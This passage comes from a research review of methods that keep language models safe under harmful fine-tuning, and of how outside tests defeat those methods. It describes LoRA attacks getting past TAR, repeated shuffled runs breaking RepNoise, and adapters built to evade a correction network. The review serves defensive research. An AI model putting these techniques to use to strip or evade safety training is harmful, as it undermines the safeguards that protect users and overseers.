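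Safe LoRA and CSULoRA treat the part of an update that lies along the safety directions as safe and the rest as suspect, whereas SaLoRA blocks the part along its safety directions and allows the rest. Both approaches can work because Safe LoRA and CSULoRA find their directions from changes in the weights, while SaLoRA finds its directions from the model's outputs on harmful requests. But the three methods don't share a single account of which updates are dangerous.

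Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained two small chat models on 20,000 examples, of which 5% were unsafe and the rest taught the models to follow detailed instructions. They used a list of refusal phrases to count the harmful requests that the models did not refuse, and also measured how well the models followed instructions.

| | Llama-3.2-3B, not refused | Llama, instructions | Gemma-3-4B, not refused | Gemma, instructions |
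|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| LoRA | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| SaLoRA | 40.6% | 81.6% | 54.6% | 85.0% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

CSULoRA reduced instruction-following by 3.8 points on Llama and did not reduce it on Gemma. Safe LoRA worked on one model and failed on the other at the same threshold, which supports the case against an all-or-nothing cut-off. The comparison is less fair to SaLoRA, which had 64 safety examples instead of about 300. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues concede that V is only a rough stand-in for safety, since it includes everything else that chat training changed.

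### An outside test of the three methods

In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) tested all three methods on adapters they had trained without safety examples for eight professional fields, including chemistry and biomedicine. On chat models, the average rate of harmful replies was 54.1% with no correction, 54.5% with SaLoRA and 43.6% with CSULoRA. Safe LoRA reduced the rate from 71.4% to 53.7% on models that had never had refusal training, although it was not designed for such models.

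These results are far worse than those the methods' developers reported. Arazzi and colleagues were comparing the methods with their own, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses, but they also offer an explanation. For each field, they trained a second adapter with safety examples mixed in and subtracted the first adapter's update from the second's. If one set of directions made every adapter safe, these differences would be similar across fields. In Qwen2.5-7B, their average cosine similarity across fields was only 0.028, so the correction that makes a medical adapter safe is almost unrelated to the one for a legal adapter.

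That measurement also used a model without refusal training, so the safety examples had to create refusals from nothing. Preserving a chat model's existing refusals may depend on fewer directions. The explanation is plausible for Safe LoRA and CSULoRA, but it does not prove that they must fail.

Arazzi and colleagues' alternative, NeWTral, is a neural network that takes the weights of an unsafe adapter and produces a corrected version. They train it beforehand on pairs of adapters, one made with safety examples and one without. It reduced harmful replies from 71.4% to 10.5% and kept most of the expertise. The corrected models refused 96% of harmful medical requests but only 77% of harmful chemistry requests. In chemistry, the knowledge a customer wants is often what makes an answer dangerous.

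NeWTral was also less effective on 14 adapters that other people had published, where it reduced harmful replies only from 49.2% to 34.9%. An adapter that the researchers designed to defeat NeWTral still answered 85% of harmful questions after the correction, compared with 2.5% for the same adapter without that preparation. Hsu and colleagues likewise warn that someone who knows how Safe LoRA works might get around it.

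### RefusalGuard

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, leave the model's weights frozen and train small low-rank edits to its internal activity instead. Before training, they find several directions in the original model's activity that control refusal. They then penalise edits that move the activity along those directions:

total loss = task loss + λ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

Here h is the activity before the edit, h′ is the activity after it, and P keeps only the part of the change that lies along the refusal directions. If the first number of a vector again represents refusal, a change of (1, 2) adds a penalty of λ and a change of (0, 2) adds none. Like SaLoRA, RefusalGuard protects the refusal directions and leaves the others free for the task, but it only discourages changes along the refusal directions, whereas SaLoRA blocks them.

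Asif and Mohammadi Amiri fine-tuned models on only ten examples, all harmful. On three safety benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B then complied with 69% to 75% of harmful requests after ordinary LoRA and 0.9% to 2.0% with RefusalGuard. For Gemma-2-9B, the ranges were 68% to 74% and 1.3% to 3.0%.

The harmfulness ratings from the same tests are hard to reconcile with these figures. With RefusalGuard, 21% to 33% of Llama's replies still received the highest harmfulness rating or close to it. The reported refusal rate is always exactly one minus the compliance rate, so the test may have counted replies as refusals even if they went on to provide harmful content. RefusalGuard still did much better than LoRA, with which 66% to 69% of replies were rated that harmful. But on one of the three benchmarks it did worse than REPBEND, an earlier method that changes a model's internal representations.

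RefusalGuard reduced the models' abilities more than the corrections applied after training did. With RefusalGuard, Llama scored 9 points lower on school mathematics than with LoRA, and about 6.5 points lower on each of two other tests. Gemma scored about 10 points lower on mathematics and 6 lower on the others.

### SafeHold

Tian and colleagues found direct evidence that a model can start with a refusal and then comply. After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on one of the cyberattack sets, they selected 32 harmful requests for which the model was still at least 90% likely to open with a refusal. For 22 of them, it refused at first and then produced harmful content. Protecting the first words of a reply, as Qi and colleagues had tried, may therefore not be enough.

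SafeHold, which Tian and colleagues published in November 2026, protects both the opening and the rest of the refusal. The provider needs eight harmful requests and one standard refusal, and uses them at every step of the customer's training:

total loss = customer's loss + 0.6 × opening loss + refusal loss

The opening loss is the KL divergence between the current and original models' probabilities for the first token of the reply, averaged over the eight requests. The refusal loss is the average of −log p over every token of the standard refusal, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The value of −log p is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. The training program adjusts a rank-16 adapter to reduce all three losses at once.

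Tian and colleagues tested SafeHold on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, again using the 300 general harmful examples. The table shows averages over the five models, except for the last row, which gives the range.

| | Original | No defence | SafeHold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious programming requests answered | 52.0% | 95.1% | 23.1% |
| Harmless XSTest requests refused | 4.3% | 59.0% | 2.7% |
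| Programming problems solved (HumanEval) | 42.0% | 38.2% | 48.4% |
| Probability of opening with a refusal | 0.52–0.92 | 0.03–0.07 | 0.34–0.77 |

With the best of five other defences, models still answered 47.4% of malicious requests. SafeHold's models were safer than the originals, so they must have learned something new from the repeated refusals as well as keeping what they had. This would also explain why a second pass through the harmful data improved safety, since that pass also doubled the refusal training. Protection varied widely by model, with Llama-3.2-3B answering 10% of malicious requests and Mistral-7B 39%.

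Both added losses contributed. With the opening loss alone, the models answered 71.9% of malicious requests, and with the refusal loss alone, 43.3%. When the opening was protected but training covered only the first token of the refusal, they answered 61.7%, so most of the benefit came from training on the complete refusal. Halving or doubling the weight on the refusal loss made all five models less safe on average. DeepSeek-Coder answered 35% of malicious requests at the original weight, 70% at half the weight, and 59% at double.

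Two other results are odd. The undefended models answered almost every malicious request but refused 59% of harmless ones, which training on compliant answers should not cause. SafeHold's models also solved more programming problems than the originals, although nothing in the training data was meant to teach programming. They may only have become better at formatting their answers as the test required. Neither result changes the main finding on malicious requests. SafeHold appeared not to reduce the models' abilities, but this still needs to be confirmed on a customer's legitimate task.

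### What the provider needs, and what the tests cover

The methods make different demands on a provider, and their developers tested them on very different data.

| Method | When it acts | What the provider needs | Harmful share of training data in the tests above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | After training | Aligned and unaligned versions of the model | 0%, 9% and 100% |
| SaLoRA | During training | About 300 safety examples and a sample of the customer's data | 0% |
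| CSULoRA | After training | Aligned and unaligned versions of the model | 5% |
| RefusalGuard | During training | Refusal directions from the original model | 100% |
| SafeHold | During training | Eight harmful requests and a standard refusal | 100% |

A developer that offers fine-tuning of its own models already has the unaligned version. A company hosting someone else's chat model may not have it, but Hsu and colleagues found that a copy of the chat model fine-tuned to lose its refusals worked about as well as the base model. Safety examples are easier to obtain, and SafeHold needs so few that a provider could write its own. SafeHold's eight examples came from a general collection but still protected against malicious programming requests.

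The share of harmful examples matters because a provider that knows a dataset is entirely harmful can refuse the job. These methods are most useful when a few harmful examples are mixed with many legitimate ones, or when harmless data accidentally weakens refusals. Safe LoRA and CSULoRA have the most direct evidence for mixed data, but they did much worse when Arazzi and colleagues tested them. The results for RefusalGuard and SafeHold come from their own developers.

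Only SafeHold's developers focused on cybersecurity. Their benchmarks consist of requests for malicious code, and many of the answers would give little help to a skilled attacker. Arazzi and colleagues' experiments with chemistry and biomedical adapters come closest to covering chemical and biological weapons, and their harmful requests were written to exploit each field's expertise. The other tests use general collections of harmful requests, so a provider worried about biological weapons would have to run its own tests.

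## How can a model be trained in advance to resist harmful fine-tuning?

When a developer releases a model's weights, any resistance to harmful fine-tuning must already be in them. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) judge such defences by four conditions. Harmful fine-tuning should take more training steps than the attacker can run, and the model should keep its ordinary abilities. The protection should hold against harmful examples the developer never saw, and harmless fine-tuning should still work about as well as before.

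### Two aims and four training losses

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) sort fifteen of these defences by how they are meant to stop an attack. An attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still capable, so a defence can succeed by preventing either. Twelve of the fifteen are mainly "anchoring" defences, which try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three are "self-destruction" defences, which let the model learn it but try to make its general ability collapse at the same time.

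They also sort the defences by the loss that the developer minimises. In their formulas, θ stands for the model's weights. The harmful loss L_h(θ) is the model's average prediction error on harmful requests paired with answers that fulfil them, so it falls as the model gets better at giving such answers. The safety loss L_s(θ) is the error on refusals of harmful requests, and the capability loss L_c(θ) is the error on ordinary tasks. Ordinary safety training minimises the sum of these two:

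L_align(θ) = L_s(θ) + L_c(θ)

The defences build on this loss in four ways.

| What the training adds | Anchoring methods | Self-destruction methods |
|---|---|---|
| Stability under small changes | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote | |
| Removal of harmful information | RepNoise, KT-IPA | |
| Simulation of a future attack | Booster, TAR, MLAC, Antibody, KT-IPA | CTRAP |
| Coupling of harmful learning to loss of ability | | SEAM, SDD |

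The boundaries between the four ideas are loose. KT-IPA uses two of them, and Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote under stability in their table but treat it as a simulated attack in their discussion. More importantly, each formula accounts for only some of the ways an attacker might fine-tune the model, and nothing limits attackers to those ways after release. Zloczower and colleagues expect the protection to fade once training goes beyond what the formula covers, and their experiments mostly confirmed this.

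### Stability under small changes

The first formula asks the model to remain safe and useful when something disturbs it:

loss = max L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ), over all δ in Δ

Here δ is a small change to the model's weights or internal activity, and Δ is the set of changes the developer wants to guard against. The maximum picks the most damaging change in that set, and λ sets how much extra weight ordinary ability gets.

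In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) train the model to give safe answers while altering its representations. They had noticed that fine-tuning on partly harmful data shifts the representations of the original safety examples, and that the shift grows with the share of harmful data. They suspect that this shift stops the model from refusing.

Each training step makes two passes through the model. The first finds the gradient g of the alignment loss with respect to the representations. The second pass raises the loss by adding the change

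ε = ρg / |g|

and updates the weights so that the model gives the safe answer anyway. The developer picks ρ, the length of the change. If ρ is 2 and g is (3, 4), which has length 5, the change is (1.2, 1.6). Latent adversarial training, which Sheshadri and colleagues used for unlearning, rests on a similar idea.

Vaccine trains a rank-8 LoRA adapter on the attention matrices and merges it into the model. Huang, Hu and Liu then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples of a harmless classification task, replacing some of them with harmful examples. These are the shares of harmful replies afterwards:

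| Harmful share of the later training data | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| 1% | 49.8% | 42.2% |
| 5% | 52.6% | 42.8% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 48.2% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 56.6% |

Accuracy on the harmless task fell by only one point on average. But the model trained with Vaccine already gave harmful replies to 43.8% of requests before the later fine-tuning, so Vaccine mostly preserved a weak safeguard. When the later task was school mathematics, Vaccine only reduced harmful replies from 68.4% to 65.0%.

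A larger ρ gives more protection but makes the model less capable. Raising it from 0.01 to 10 cut harmful replies from 54.4% to 44.2%, while accuracy on the later task fell from 94.4% to 89.0%. The second pass also doubles the training time. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) saves memory by changing the representations in only some of the layers.

Vaccine assumes that later training won't move the representations much further than ρ. Huang and colleagues designed it for a provider that fine-tunes models for customers, and they argue that such a provider would easily spot a dataset with a large share of harmful examples. That argument doesn't apply to downloaded weights.

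LoX is meant to provide the same stability without further training. According to Zloczower and colleagues, it estimates the main directions in which safety training changed the weights, then moves the weights further in those directions. Safe LoRA also starts from the difference between the weights before and after safety training.

### Removal of harmful information

The second formula tries to leave the attacker's training with nothing useful to build on:

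loss = L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ; D_h)

D_h is a set of harmful examples, and α and β are weights. The minus sign means that training raises the harmful loss. R_purge is a penalty for usable information in the model's representations of the harmful examples.

Rosati and colleagues' method, RepNoise, measures how far the model's representations of harmful text are from random noise at each layer and penalises the difference. Only raising the loss on harmful text might change mainly the last layers. The model would then stop writing harmful text, but its earlier layers would keep most of the information needed to write it, and fine-tuning could quickly restore the ability.

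Their experiments support this reasoning. They fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful answers, in six attacks of varying strength, and had a classifier rate the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.05 before the attacks.

| Defence | Harmfulness after the attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47–0.74 |
| More refusal training | 0.74–0.76 |
| Higher harmful loss, no noise | 0.26–0.77 |
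| RepNoise | 0.08–0.13 |

Additional refusal training gave no protection. RepNoise stopped working when Rosati and colleagues froze the first ten layers while training the defence, but freezing layers 20 to 31 made almost no difference. These tests imply that RepNoise normally trains all of the model's weights rather than an adapter.

The protected model lost little general ability. Its MMLU score fell from 46% to 45%, and its score on a test of school science fell from 74% to 72%. It also learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the original model did. After training on one of those tasks, however, it was easier to attack. Its harmfulness after an attack reached 0.27, compared with 0.08 when the same attack was made without the harmless training. A user with no bad intentions might therefore weaken the defence before any attack.

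RepNoise relies on the attacker's examples resembling the developer's. When Rosati and colleagues left whole categories of harm, such as crime or violence, out of the defence's training data, the model still resisted training on them, but all the examples came from the same collection, BeaverTails. Training on a different collection of harmful questions could break the defence. The researchers think it unlikely that real defenders will have data that overlaps much with an attacker's. They also report that stronger training on more data defeats RepNoise.

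The RepNoise researchers also tried to include malicious code, but their starting models did not refuse to write it. RepNoise can only protect a refusal that a model already has, so they dropped the experiment. This leaves RepNoise untested against malicious code, one of the main dangers for a developer worried about cyberattacks.

### Simulation of a future attack

A developer can also attack the model during training and improve whatever survives:

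loss = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h)

Here θ′ denotes the model's weights after a simulated round of harmful fine-tuning on D_h. R penalises the model's behaviour at θ′, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. If R penalises compliance with harmful requests, the result is an anchoring defence. CTRAP uses the same formula to make the model self-destruct, training it to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token after one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning.

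Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, also simulate a single step. Their penalty is the progress that the step makes:

R = L_h(θ) − L_h(θ′)

If the step lowers the harmful loss from 3.0 to 2.6, the penalty is 0.4. Training then adjusts θ so that a step of the same size lowers the loss by less. The flatness term in BECON works similarly. Huang, Hu and colleagues report that Booster made fine-tuned models less harmful without reducing their performance on users' tasks. A developer can apply the penalty while training either all the weights or an adapter. The protection depends on whatever slows the attacker's first step also slowing the later ones, although those steps start from weights that Booster's training didn't cover.

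### TAR

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker who can change the weights in any way but has limited computing power, for example enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning. They simulate attacks of up to 64 steps. Their method, TAR, trains all of the model's weights in two stages.

The first stage installs an ordinary safeguard, which does not need to resist tampering. To suppress hazardous knowledge, the program pushes the model's representation of each token in hazardous text towards a random vector assigned to that token. For refusals, the safeguard is the model's existing refusal training.

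The second stage alternates between attack and defence. The program copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text or harmful replies. At several points along the way, it tests the copy on separate examples and calculates the gradient of a tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the safeguard is holding. It averages these gradients into g_TR, discards the copy and updates the original weights:

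θ_new = θ − η(λ_TR g_TR + λ_retain g_retain)

Here η is the size of the update, and the two λs set the balance between resistance and general ability. The gradient g_retain, computed on a retain set of harmless text, reduces the model's prediction error on that text and keeps the model's representations of it close to what they were after the first stage.

Calculating g_TR exactly would require tracing how each change to the original weights alters every step of the attack, which is impractical with billions of weights. TAR instead assumes that the attack shifts the weights by the same amount wherever they start. Suppose the attack moves a single weight from 1.0 to 1.4, and the gradient at 1.4 indicates that lowering the weight by 0.1 would strengthen the safeguard. TAR then lowers the original weight to 0.9, assuming the same attack would now move it to 1.3.

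#### Separate objectives for knowledge and refusal

For hazardous knowledge, the update maximises the attacked model's entropy, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and p is the probability the model gives to each. With two possible tokens, H is 0.69 when both have a probability of 0.5 and 0.33 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. A model with maximum entropy gives every token the same probability, so its predictions don't indicate how a hazardous text continues.

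An older method, MLAC, maximised the attacker's prediction error directly. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to produce a very large error in the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the attack then recovered. Maximising entropy instead eventually held the attack back over all 64 steps.

For refusals, maximum entropy would be the wrong target, because the model should still give a coherent refusal. TAR uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares the probabilities of two replies to the same request. In its simplest form,

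loss = −log σ(log p_refusal − log p_harmful)

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the two replies are equally likely and about 0.05 when the refusal is twenty times as likely as the harmful reply. TAR's version also takes into account how likely the original model found each reply. The simulated attack trains the copy on harmful replies, and the update then changes the original weights so that an attacked copy would still prefer to refuse.

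#### Results on hazardous knowledge

Tamirisa and colleagues made three protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one for each subject. They attacked the biology model in 26 ways and the other two in 24. Most attacks ran for 500 steps, about eight times as long as those simulated during training. The table gives scores on WMDP and on MMLU subjects unrelated to the hazard.

| | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
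|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, no defence | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| WMDP, RMU before attacks | 31.2% | 27.5% | 29.5% |
| WMDP, RMU after attacks | 64.9% | 46.0% | 42.2% |
| WMDP, TAR before attacks | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| WMDP, TAR after attacks | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Other MMLU subjects, no defence | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Other MMLU subjects, TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

RMU and the other unlearning methods compared lost most of their effect, while TAR kept the average score close to chance. There was less performance to recover in chemistry and cybersecurity, since the unprotected model scored under 50% in both.

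The averages don't show how widely the biology scores varied between attacks. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) give the score after each attack in the conference version of the paper. Of the 26 attacks, 18 left the biology model at 30% or below, but six raised it above 50%. The two attacks that trained LoRA adapters reached 68% and 62%, close to the score without any defence. TAR's simulated attacks had all trained every weight, so its training included no low-rank attacks. The highest scores after any attack were 38% in chemistry and 36% in cybersecurity.

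TAR's protection therefore depends on real attacks resembling the simulated ones in more than length. Tamirisa and colleagues found that they could repair particular weaknesses by adding attacks to the simulations, though a developer can add only the attacks it has thought of. One kind of attack raised an earlier biology model's score to 58.7%. After they added a short version of that attack to the simulations, the same kind of attack raised the score to only 29.7%, and the average score over all attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%.

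Resistance also depends on how long the attacker fine-tunes the model. In one test of TAR, the attacker's prediction error stayed high for all 1,000 steps, whereas LLMU's protection failed in fewer than 20. After outside researchers questioned these results, Tamirisa and colleagues fixed a mistake in how their tests shuffled the data. In the corrected tests, TAR's resistance was consistent up to 500 steps and varied between runs after that.

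#### What TAR costs

TAR lowered MMLU scores in unrelated subjects by 10.6 points on average, far more than RMU's loss of one or two points. Much of TAR's loss may be avoidable. In Tamirisa and colleagues' biology experiments, lowering λ_TR from 4 to 1 raised the model's MMLU score from 54.7% to 62.5%. It also made the model less resistant, raising its average WMDP score after attacks from 35.2% to 39.9%.

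Both stages were necessary. With only the initial safeguard, the biology score rose to 61.6% after attacks. When the model was trained only with the simulated attacks, the score was 35.5% after attacks but 47.3% before them, so it would have answered many of the questions without tampering.

The protected models can still learn harmless subjects. Fine-tuning the biology model on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its WMDP score by only two points. When TAR resists fine-tuning on hazardous text, however, the model's general ability also ends up low. Tamirisa and colleagues regard this as the attacker's problem, but they warn that harmless users must keep such text out of their own data. A biology laboratory could find this difficult, since its legitimate data may look much like the text TAR resists.

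For refusals, TAR achieved much less. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned several models on harmful conversations and measured how often jailbreaks then succeeded:

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Jailbreaks before attacks | Jailbreaks after attacks | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 14.7% | 72.5% | 8.1 |
| Representation rerouting | 1.4% | 84.8% | 8.0 |
| TAR | 31.4% | 63.9% | 6.3 |

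TAR did best after the fine-tuning attacks, but jailbreaks still succeeded almost two-thirds of the time. Before the attacks, jailbreaks succeeded twice as often as with ordinary refusal training, and the model was noticeably worse at conversation. Few developers would accept that tradeoff. TAR is much easier to justify as a way to suppress hazardous knowledge.

### Generated LoRA attacks

Simulating attacks step by step takes a lot of computing power. For the biology model, TAR ran 750 rounds of up to 64 steps, or about 48,000 simulated steps, on eight large GPUs. Longer simulations made the resistance last longer, so a developer can get more protection by using more computing power. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses this approach.

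*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) replaces simulated fine-tuning with a second neural network, which takes the model's internal activity on a harmful request as input and generates a LoRA update meant to make the model comply. The two networks train in turns. The attacking network learns to generate updates that make a harmful reply more likely than a safe one, and the model learns to prefer the safe reply with the update in place. The model also trains on ordinary tasks without the update, to preserve its general ability. Training changes only a rank-16 adapter in the protected model.

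Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on data that was one-fifth harmful. Models given ordinary safety training beforehand then gave harmful replies to 32–44% of requests, compared with 5–10% for models trained with AntiDote. The rates were 8–14% with Booster, which did slightly better than AntiDote on one model, and 24–33% with TAR. AntiDote reportedly reduced general ability by less than half a point.

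These figures are weak evidence of how AntiDote would fare under the attacks in TAR's biology tests, which mostly used hazardous text alone and measured knowledge, not refusals. AntiDote relies on its attacking network to generate updates that resemble the changes made by real fine-tuning. This resemblance seems most plausible for attackers who use LoRA themselves, the kind that TAR handled worst in biology. An attacker who trains all the weights can make changes that no low-rank update can reproduce.

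### Coupling harmful learning to loss of ability

The last formula doesn't try to stop harmful learning. It tries to make it ruinous:

loss = L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c)

D_c is a set of ordinary tasks, and L_couple is low when getting better at the harmful examples in D_h makes the model worse at those tasks.

*Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) does this with gradients, in a method called SEAM. Let g_h be the gradient of the harmful loss and g_c the gradient of the capability loss. An attacker who takes a small step of size s against g_h changes the capability loss by approximately

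−s(g_h · g_c)

Suppose s is 0.1 and g_h is (1, 0). If g_c is (0.8, 0.6), the two gradients point in similar directions and the capability loss falls by 0.08, so the attack makes the model slightly better at ordinary tasks. If g_c is (−0.8, 0.6), the capability loss rises by 0.08. SEAM trains the weights to minimize the cosine between the two gradients, which pushes them toward opposing directions.

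A short attack might finish before it had done much damage to the model's ability. SEAM therefore also raises the harmful loss, so that the attacker needs more steps, each of which reduces that ability further. In that respect it is also an anchoring method. The developer can calculate the gradients for all the weights or for an adapter. Either way, SEAM makes the gradients oppose each other at the released weights, and its protection depends on them staying opposed as the attacker's training changes the weights.

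*SDD* (2025) aims for the same effect using only training examples. It pairs harmful requests with well-written answers about something else, so a request for malware might get advice on growing tomatoes. The examples work with any kind of fine-tuning, including LoRA. According to Zloczower and colleagues, an attacker who wants real answers has to undo this habit, which should also damage the model's ability to follow instructions. SDD assumes that the attacker can't teach the model to answer harmful requests without spoiling its answers to ordinary ones.

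*SDD* reports a marked decline in general ability after harmful fine-tuning and no effect on users with benign intentions. But the decline depends on the content of the data, not the user's intentions, so a company that fine-tunes a model on harmful messages to teach it to detect them could conceivably trigger it too.

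## Do resistant models hold up when other researchers test them?

Resistant models usually withstand far less harmful fine-tuning in other researchers' tests than their developers report. Casper and colleagues point out that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that the best result they know of from outside testers is resistance to several hundred training steps. Ordinary safety training and unlearning have repeatedly failed within dozens of steps.

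Part of this gap comes from comparing training examples with training steps. Each step uses several examples, so at 16 examples a step, 5,000 examples take only about 310 steps. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison with both figures in steps, which makes the gap look wider than it is. But some developers did claim resistance to thousands of steps. The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps, and a later outside test got past TAR in 66.

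### The same attacks, run again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined TAR and RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* because the developers of both had stated clearly what their defences should withstand. Like the developers, they used only fine-tuning attacks, which they ran on the released models.

RepNoise's original test code always presented the training examples in the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues turned on random shuffling, changed nothing else, and ran each attack five times. At two attack settings, the most successful of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack. With shuffling turned off, they reproduced the published figures, which came from only one of many possible orderings of the examples.

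The same thing happened with TAR. Its developers had reported that two attacks on the biology model failed completely and that a third raised its WMDP score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each of the three attacks five times, each attack's best run scored above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

These differences matter because an attacker can keep the best run and discard the others. Suppose an attack succeeds only one time in three. The chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is

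1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.87

A developer who runs the attack once will probably see it fail, while an attacker who runs it five times will probably succeed.

Averaging over different attacks can hide a weakness in the same way. The first version of the TAR paper reported a mean over 28 attacks, but 20 of them applied one method to one dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, which got past the defence. If 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two raise it to 65%, the average is only 28%.

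Attacks also became much more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training software with a widely used library or slightly adjusted the training procedure. TAR's resistance seemed to depend on fine-tuning becoming unstable in its first few steps, which doesn't happen in every run.

### Hidden knowledge and missed side effects

The safeguard in one version of TAR's biology model failed without any further training. The model scored about 25% on WMDP in the standard test, which compares the probabilities it assigns to the letters A to D. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had GPT-4o or a person read the full replies, it scored above 45%. The model had kept much of its knowledge, which the standard test had not detected.

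TAR's developers then released a corrected version, because biology texts had got into the first version's retain set. Changing the format no longer exposed the new version's knowledge, but the model often answered ordinary biology questions with nonsense. Qi and colleagues asked 100 harmless questions, such as what microbiology is, and used another language model to calculate the replies' perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. Perplexity was 3.8 for the original model, 5.0 for the first TAR version and 16.4 for the corrected one.

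The corrected version did badly in other subjects as well:

| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered, SORRY-Bench | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered, HEx-PHI | 4.3% | 18.8% |

TAR's developers had measured general ability mainly with MMLU, where the model only has to pick a letter. A model that can no longer write a coherent solution may still pick the right letter fairly often, which is probably why MMLU scores fell much less than mathematics scores. The last two rows show that training a model to withhold biological knowledge also made it refuse less in general.

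TAR and RepNoise are both supposed to remove harmful information from a model. In a test similar to Deeb and Roger's, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the protected models on unrelated, harmless material, which could not reteach the removed information. This largely restored the TAR model's WMDP score, and 100 harmless examples were enough to make the RepNoise model answer many harmful questions again.

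### Searching for the worst case

An attacker will also try different methods. Hossain and colleagues used their TamperBench toolkit to apply nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Two used harmless fine-tuning, six used harmful fine-tuning, and one altered the model's internal activity while it ran. For each model and attack, they ran 40 trials and, among the variations that stayed within their 10% limit on lost ability, kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score.

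For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74. Among undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Across all models, harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 when it used LoRA, so the attack is almost as effective with LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources.

The models Hossain and colleagues tested included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with a published defence and weights released by the defence's developers. Rerouting and LAT did not noticeably reduce harmfulness after attacks. CRL, which extends rerouting, helped a little against accidental increases in harmfulness. After harmless fine-tuning, the CRL model's harmfulness averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. After harmful fine-tuning, both averaged 0.85.

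TAR lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to about 0.76, but it also cut MMLU-Pro from about 45% to 18% before any attack. The model didn't give the required letter in 22% of its answers, but the score was still only 24% when another language model graded the answers by content instead. A less capable model also writes less useful answers to harmful requests, so part of TAR's apparent protection may be a side effect of this damage.

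The size of TAR's protection also depends on the grader. Hossain and colleagues scored the replies again with a smaller StrongREJECT grader, which gave the TAR model an average of 0.41 after harmful attacks, against 0.76 for the undefended model. The test may not have been fair, however. Hossain and colleagues seem to have tested TAR's biology model, because they compare its loss of ability with the figure TAR's developers gave for that version. Its training was meant to suppress knowledge of biology, while StrongREJECT mostly measures refusal of other kinds of request.

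#### Defences rebuilt from their descriptions

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, using the original papers' recommended settings. With four of the defences, including Booster and SDD, average harmfulness after attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B was within 0.04 of the undefended level. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

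Targeted Vaccine and CTRL did worse. On the two Llama models, they cut MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, and average harmfulness after attacks was still at least 0.70. CTRL's training data may be partly responsible for its lost ability, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same data caused a similar collapse. Targeted Vaccine's original tests measured ability only after a user's own fine-tuning, so the method may never have been meant to leave the model useful before then.

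Several of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, such as a customer who slips a few harmful examples into a large dataset. Hossain and colleagues therefore also tried an attack of at most 64 steps with only 2% harmful data, and tuned Booster and a version of TAR to resist it. Tuning lowered Booster's score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. TAR's score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 0.39 to 0.22. Tuning usually also reduced the loss of general ability.

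These results are useful to a provider that can limit how its customers train a model, but they don't apply to downloaded weights. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of both defences, tuned or not, ended at 0.82 or higher.

#### Larger models

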